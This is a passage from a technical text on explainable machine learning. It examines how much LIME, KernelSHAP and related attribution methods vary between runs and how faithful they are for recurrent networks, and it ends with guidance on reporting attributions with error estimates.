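| 4 | 0.021 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.013 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.008 | 1% |

Closer scores require more runs. If the second score were 0.099 instead of 0.08, the gap would be 20 times smaller, and reducing the chance of a wrong order to 1% would take about 400 times as many runs, nearly 10,000. It would then be sensible to report that the two timesteps matter about equally.

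The timestep ranked first in a single run also tends to have an inflated score, because a timestep is more likely to rank first when error raises its score. In this example, the higher of the two scores averages 0.109, which is above both true values.

In practice, the errors in different timesteps' scores are not quite independent, because KernelSHAP forces the scores to add up to a fixed total. If it gives one timestep too much credit, it must give others too little. With many timesteps, this has little effect on any one pair of scores.

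### Repeated runs on recurrent networks

Bento and colleagues measured how much TimeSHAP's explanations of their fraud-detecting GRU varied between runs. They took 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, ran TimeSHAP ten times with up to 32,000 sampled coalitions, and calculated the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the event scores. The network and the replacement values (training averages) stayed the same, so the variation came from sampling coalitions.

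| | No pruning | Chosen tolerance (0.025) | Coarsest tolerance (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Median number of events to score | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact scores | 10.0% | 58.3% | 78.8% |

Without pruning, a typical score varied between runs by more than its own size. Pruning reduced this variation but also removed detail. At the coarsest tolerance, a median sequence of about 139 events gets only nine scores. Even at the tolerance Bento and colleagues chose, the standard deviation was about as large as the mean. If the errors are independent, averaging ten runs would reduce it to about 0.31 times the mean.

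Part of the improvement may come from the measure itself. Dividing by the mean makes scores close to zero look very unstable, and pruning merges the old events whose scores are close to zero. The table therefore doesn't show how much more precise the scores of the important events became.

LIME did no better on an LSTM. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained one to predict sepsis from 25 features over 24 hours (600 entries), then explained its prediction for each of two randomly selected patients 20 times. They compared runs using the Jaccard index, the number of entries two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Their method is unrelated to the one of the same name by Gaudel and colleagues.

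| | Patient 1, top entry | Patient 1, top five | Patient 2, top entry | Patient 2, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| S-LIME, up to 100,000 samples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Two runs of ordinary LIME agreed on the most important entry only about a third of the time, and their top-five lists typically shared only one or two entries. A doctor who ran LIME once might have concluded that the network relied on a recent temperature, while a colleague who ran it again might have concluded that it relied on a different measurement from a different hour.

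### Measuring LIME's stability

Users can detect this problem by running LIME several times and comparing the results. Visani and colleagues propose two indices for this. One, the variables stability index (VSI), takes every pair of runs, divides the number of selected features they share by the number each run selects, and averages the results. If the first and third of three runs select days 1, 2 and 3, and the second selects days 1, 2 and 4, then one pair shares all its days and the other two pairs share 2/3 of theirs, so the VSI is 78%.

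The coefficients stability index (CSI) measures how well the scores agree across runs. For each selected feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around each run's score and calculates the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. It then averages this share over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a gradient-boosted tree model of credit risk with 20 features. Ten LIME runs for one loan applicant took 10 to 12 seconds. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings, but with a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty on large weights, LIME produced a different explanation for the same applicant each time.

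A ranking can still be unstable when both indices are high. In the example with scores of 0.10 and 0.08, a surrogate with only those two timesteps always selects both, so the VSI is 100%. The scores are noisy, so their confidence intervals are wide and overlap in more than 99% of pairs, which makes the CSI nearly perfect too. Yet 43% of pairs differ on which timestep matters more.

### Making LIME more stable

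Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME builds a stability test into the explanation. It adds features to the surrogate one at a time, choosing at each step the column most correlated with what the surrogate has yet to explain. Before accepting a choice, it compares the best candidate with the runner-up and tests whether their order would hold in a new sample:

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z × √(2s² / n)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two candidates' correlation strengths, n is the number of altered inputs, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single altered input, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling noise in both the current sample and the hypothetical repeat.

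If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs and starts again. For example, if 1,000 samples give a gap of one standard error but the test requires 1.645, it increases the sample to 1,000 × 1.645² ≈ 2,700. The user sets a maximum sample size, because two equally important features would otherwise keep the algorithm running indefinitely.

S-LIME's better results on the LSTM therefore require up to 100 times as many network runs. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, and they leave open how to alter temporal data properly.

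Another approach is to change the kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the most stable setting that still gives a relevant local explanation, using R² to measure how closely the surrogate fits. Widening the kernel can make the fit more stable but also makes it less local.

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes LIME's randomness altogether. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster containing the training case nearest to the input, and fits the linear surrogate to that cluster. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on one patient per model, using three medical datasets. DLIME returned the same features every time. LIME's average Jaccard distance between runs (1 minus the Jaccard index) was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for small feedforward networks.

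DLIME's perfect score follows from its design and is not evidence of faithfulness. Zafar and Khan divided each dataset into two clusters, and one dataset had only 80 usable patients, so a patient's "neighbourhood" could contain much of the data. They acknowledge that small datasets may make the surrogate less accurate.

For a recurrent network, DLIME would at least use real windows, although the surrogate would have difficulty telling similar neighbouring days apart.

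### Error estimates for KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show how to estimate the error in each estimated Shapley value. They prove that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. The original version is harder to analyse, but in their experiments its variance also fell in proportion to 1/n and was much lower than the modified version's. The original also had almost no bias, so its average over many runs was close to the exact value.

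To estimate the error of a long run, Covert and Lee calculate several independent explanations from smaller samples of m coalitions along the way and measure how much these differ. The variance of the full explanation is then approximately

variance with n coalitions ≈ (m / n) × variance with m coalitions

Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, so the number needed can be estimated early. Suppose that after 1,000 coalitions the scores range from 0 to 0.10 and the largest standard deviation is 0.03, or 30% of the range. Reducing it to 1% of the range means making it 30 times smaller, which takes 900 times as many coalitions. For 20 timesteps, that total of 900,000 is almost as many as an exact calculation would need.

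Covert and Lee also improved KernelSHAP with little extra computation by sampling coalitions in opposite pairs. If one altered window keeps timesteps 1 and 3 of five, the next keeps timesteps 2, 4 and 5, so each timestep is present in half of the samples. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. None of their models was recurrent, but the method uses only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to an LSTM unchanged.

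*Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reduces KernelSHAP's variation between runs by selecting coalitions in layers, each containing all the coalitions of one size. This makes the selection less random, but if the method always omits the same coalitions, every run misses the information they would have provided.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) provides tests of which ranks are reliable, which error estimates for individual scores do not directly show. One test counts how many of the top ranks in a finished explanation are statistically significant. Other methods keep sampling until the set of top K features is statistically significant. In one set of experiments, at a 5% error rate, the test of finished SHAP explanations failed to confirm even the top-ranked feature on more than a quarter of inputs.

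*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that explanations can be inconsistent even when a model is highly confident in its prediction. Some disagreement between runs also remained with improved methods of estimating the scores.

All these estimates and tests concern sampling error for a fixed value function v. If every run uses the same 100 background windows, the confidence intervals leave out the error from choosing those windows. To include it, users would have to draw a new background set for each run.

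### Why a repeatable explanation can still be wrong

The easiest way to make an explanation repeatable is to fix the random seed, the number that determines which random samples the software draws. But if the first run ranked two timesteps in the wrong order, every later run with that seed will repeat the mistake.

Explanations can also converge on a misleading answer as the sample grows. In the hand-built LSTM that loses its memory when it reads a zero, every exact calculation gives the irrelevant letter "c" the same undeserved credit. Similarly, taking more samples would give a more precise estimate of how an LSTM reacts to LIME's jagged temperature records, but not of how it uses the real window.

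Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, measured stability and faithfulness separately. They predicted the outcomes of business processes, such as loan applications and hospital visits, and explained each prediction ten times. SHAP was almost perfectly stable, scoring 1.00 on every dataset for selecting the same ten features each time. LIME scored 0.81, 0.57 and 0.24 on the loan data, depending on how the data were encoded. The lowest score came from the encoding that gave the events at each step their own columns, much as LIME's tool for recurrent networks does.

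These results do not show that SHAP is stable for recurrent networks, because all the models were built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The paper does not name the SHAP algorithm, but it was probably TreeSHAP, which calculates exact scores from the structure of the trees and so has no sampling noise. The perfect stability and running times of under a second fit this. TreeSHAP cannot explain an LSTM, and the methods that can are often much less stable, as TimeSHAP's ten-run test showed.

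To test faithfulness, Velmurugan and colleagues moved the most important features outside the range the explanation had identified and measured the average relative change in the predicted probability. A larger change indicates a more faithful explanation. The table shows the results for one of the three encodings.

| Method | Manufacturing | Sepsis cases | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
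| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

SHAP was more faithful than LIME, but by much less than its lead in stability might suggest, and Velmurugan and colleagues found no pattern linking stability with faithfulness. However, they tested faithfulness by changing the features that occurred most often across ten pooled explanations. Pooling would have removed much of LIME's sampling noise before the test. The results therefore suggest that ten pooled LIME runs can be nearly as faithful as SHAP, but they do not show how faithful a single run is.

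### Smoothing over time

Scores can also vary from one timestep to the next within a single explanation. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, treat such jumps as noise. Their LSTM reads the positions of 25 body joints over 100 video frames and detects whether a person has fallen. Their method, T-SHAP, replaces each SHAP score by the average of the scores in the surrounding frames:

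new score at frame t = average of the scores from frame t − w to frame t + w

With the chosen setting, w = 2, each average covers five frames. The stability measure is the average squared change in the scores from one frame to the next. Smoothing almost inevitably reduces this change, whether or not it makes the scores more faithful.

For example, suppose a network uses only the fifth of nine frames, so the correct score is 1 for frame 5 and 0 for the rest. T-SHAP gives 0.2 to each of frames 3 to 7. The explanation is 25 times more stable by Saleh and Tabatabaei's measure, but four-fifths of the credit goes to frames the network ignores.

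Smoothing can also change the sum of the scores. The averages near the end of the sequence cover fewer frames, so if the network uses only the last frame, T-SHAP gives 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20 to the last three. These add up to 0.78 instead of 1, so the scores no longer have local accuracy. This is a drawback for recurrent networks, which often rely heavily on the most recent steps.

Saleh and Tabatabaei did test faithfulness separately, with a deletion test that used zeros. Higher values of their measure are better.

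| Explanation | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| SHAP without smoothing | 0.89 |
| T-SHAP, w = 1 (three frames) | 0.85 |
| T-SHAP, w = 2 (five frames) | 0.91 |
| T-SHAP, w = 3 (seven frames) | 0.93 |

Heavier smoothing scored better than no smoothing, but light smoothing scored worse. If smoothing only removed noise, averaging three frames should already have helped. The higher scores may also arise because smoothing puts neighbouring frames next to each other in the ranking, which a deletion test may reward even if the explanation is no more faithful. Researchers could check this by smoothing random scores in the same way and running the same test. They could also plant a signal in a single frame to see how much detail the smoothing destroys.

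The stability results are less informative because Saleh and Tabatabaei summarise them in words, rating SHAP "medium" and T-SHAP "high". These ratings also concern variation between frames, so T-SHAP could still give different scores when run again.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared directly, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

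Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several models. One was an LSTM that sorted news articles into four topics with 91% accuracy. For each pair of methods, they compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement, the share of those 11 positions at which two methods put the same word, was below 0.1 for most pairs, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings.

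Rank agreement is a strict measure, though. If one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, A, B, C, both have the same top four, but rank agreement is zero because no word is in the same position. The correlations between complete rankings were less alarming, at 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME paired with other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of these differences. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of altered inputs until the scores no longer changed much, which took 500 for the LSTM. Two methods can also disagree and both be faithful, since a gradient method may rank timesteps by sensitivity while SHAP ranks them by contribution.

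LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images, where they scored a limited number of regions instead of single words. Their rank correlation was 0.90 for a convolutional network. Grouping timesteps into segments might also make the two methods agree more on a recurrent network, but this study did not test that.

### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a feedforward network that predicted the risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7% for gradient × input.

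Their reasons had little to do with evidence about the model:

- About 33% of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared.
- Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better.
- A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

Choosing the more intuitive explanation means judging it by plausibility rather than faithfulness.

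Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules for settling disagreements, or no way of settling them. This figure is based on only 14 participants, those who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five did not know what to do, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were.

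*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree. Users could then avoid having to choose between methods, but the training changes the model being explained and cannot help with a network already in use. Two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as using the same unrealistic replacement values.

### What is known about trust

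Researchers often give trust as a reason for making explanations more stable. Zhou and colleagues write that instability harms users' trust, and Zafar and Khan expect changing explanations to create distrust in medicine. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tested its claim on users. Krishna and colleagues recorded which explanation people preferred, but not whether conflicting explanations changed their trust in the model's predictions. In Saluja and colleagues' study of sales forecasts, each participant saw explanations from at most one method, so none saw two methods conflict.

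An experiment could settle whether disagreement between runs lowers trust by showing some users several runs that agree and others several runs that disagree, with the same model and predictions. It should record how often users follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. A general fall in trust would be hard to interpret, because users might be sensibly relying less on a noisy explanation or wrongly rejecting good predictions because of it. Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake of trusting an unstable explanation, since someone who sees only one run, or several with the same seed, has no reason to suspect any variation.

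### What a report of an attribution should state

A reader needs enough information to repeat the explanation and judge which differences between scores are real:

- **The question:** the trained network, the output being explained, and whether the scores measure contributions or sensitivities.
- **The players and replacements:** what each score covers, what replaces a removed player, and the size and source of the background set.
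- **The settings:** the algorithm, the number of altered windows and, for LIME, the kernel width, the number of reported columns and the surrogate's R².
- **The variation:** the number of runs with different seeds, the average score and its error, and whether the background set also changed between runs.
- **Retraining:** how many separately trained networks gave similar results, if the report draws conclusions beyond one network.
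- **Faithfulness:** which test the explanation passed, and whether that test used the same replacement values as the explainer.

Ranking two timesteps requires an error estimate for the difference between their scores. After 25 runs of the earlier example, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.10 ± 0.012 for the first timestep and 0.08 ± 0.012 for the second. The difference is 0.02 ± 0.017, which excludes zero, so the report can rank the first timestep ahead of the second even though their individual intervals overlap. After a single run, the difference would be 0.02 ± 0.083, which includes zero, so the report should leave the two unranked.
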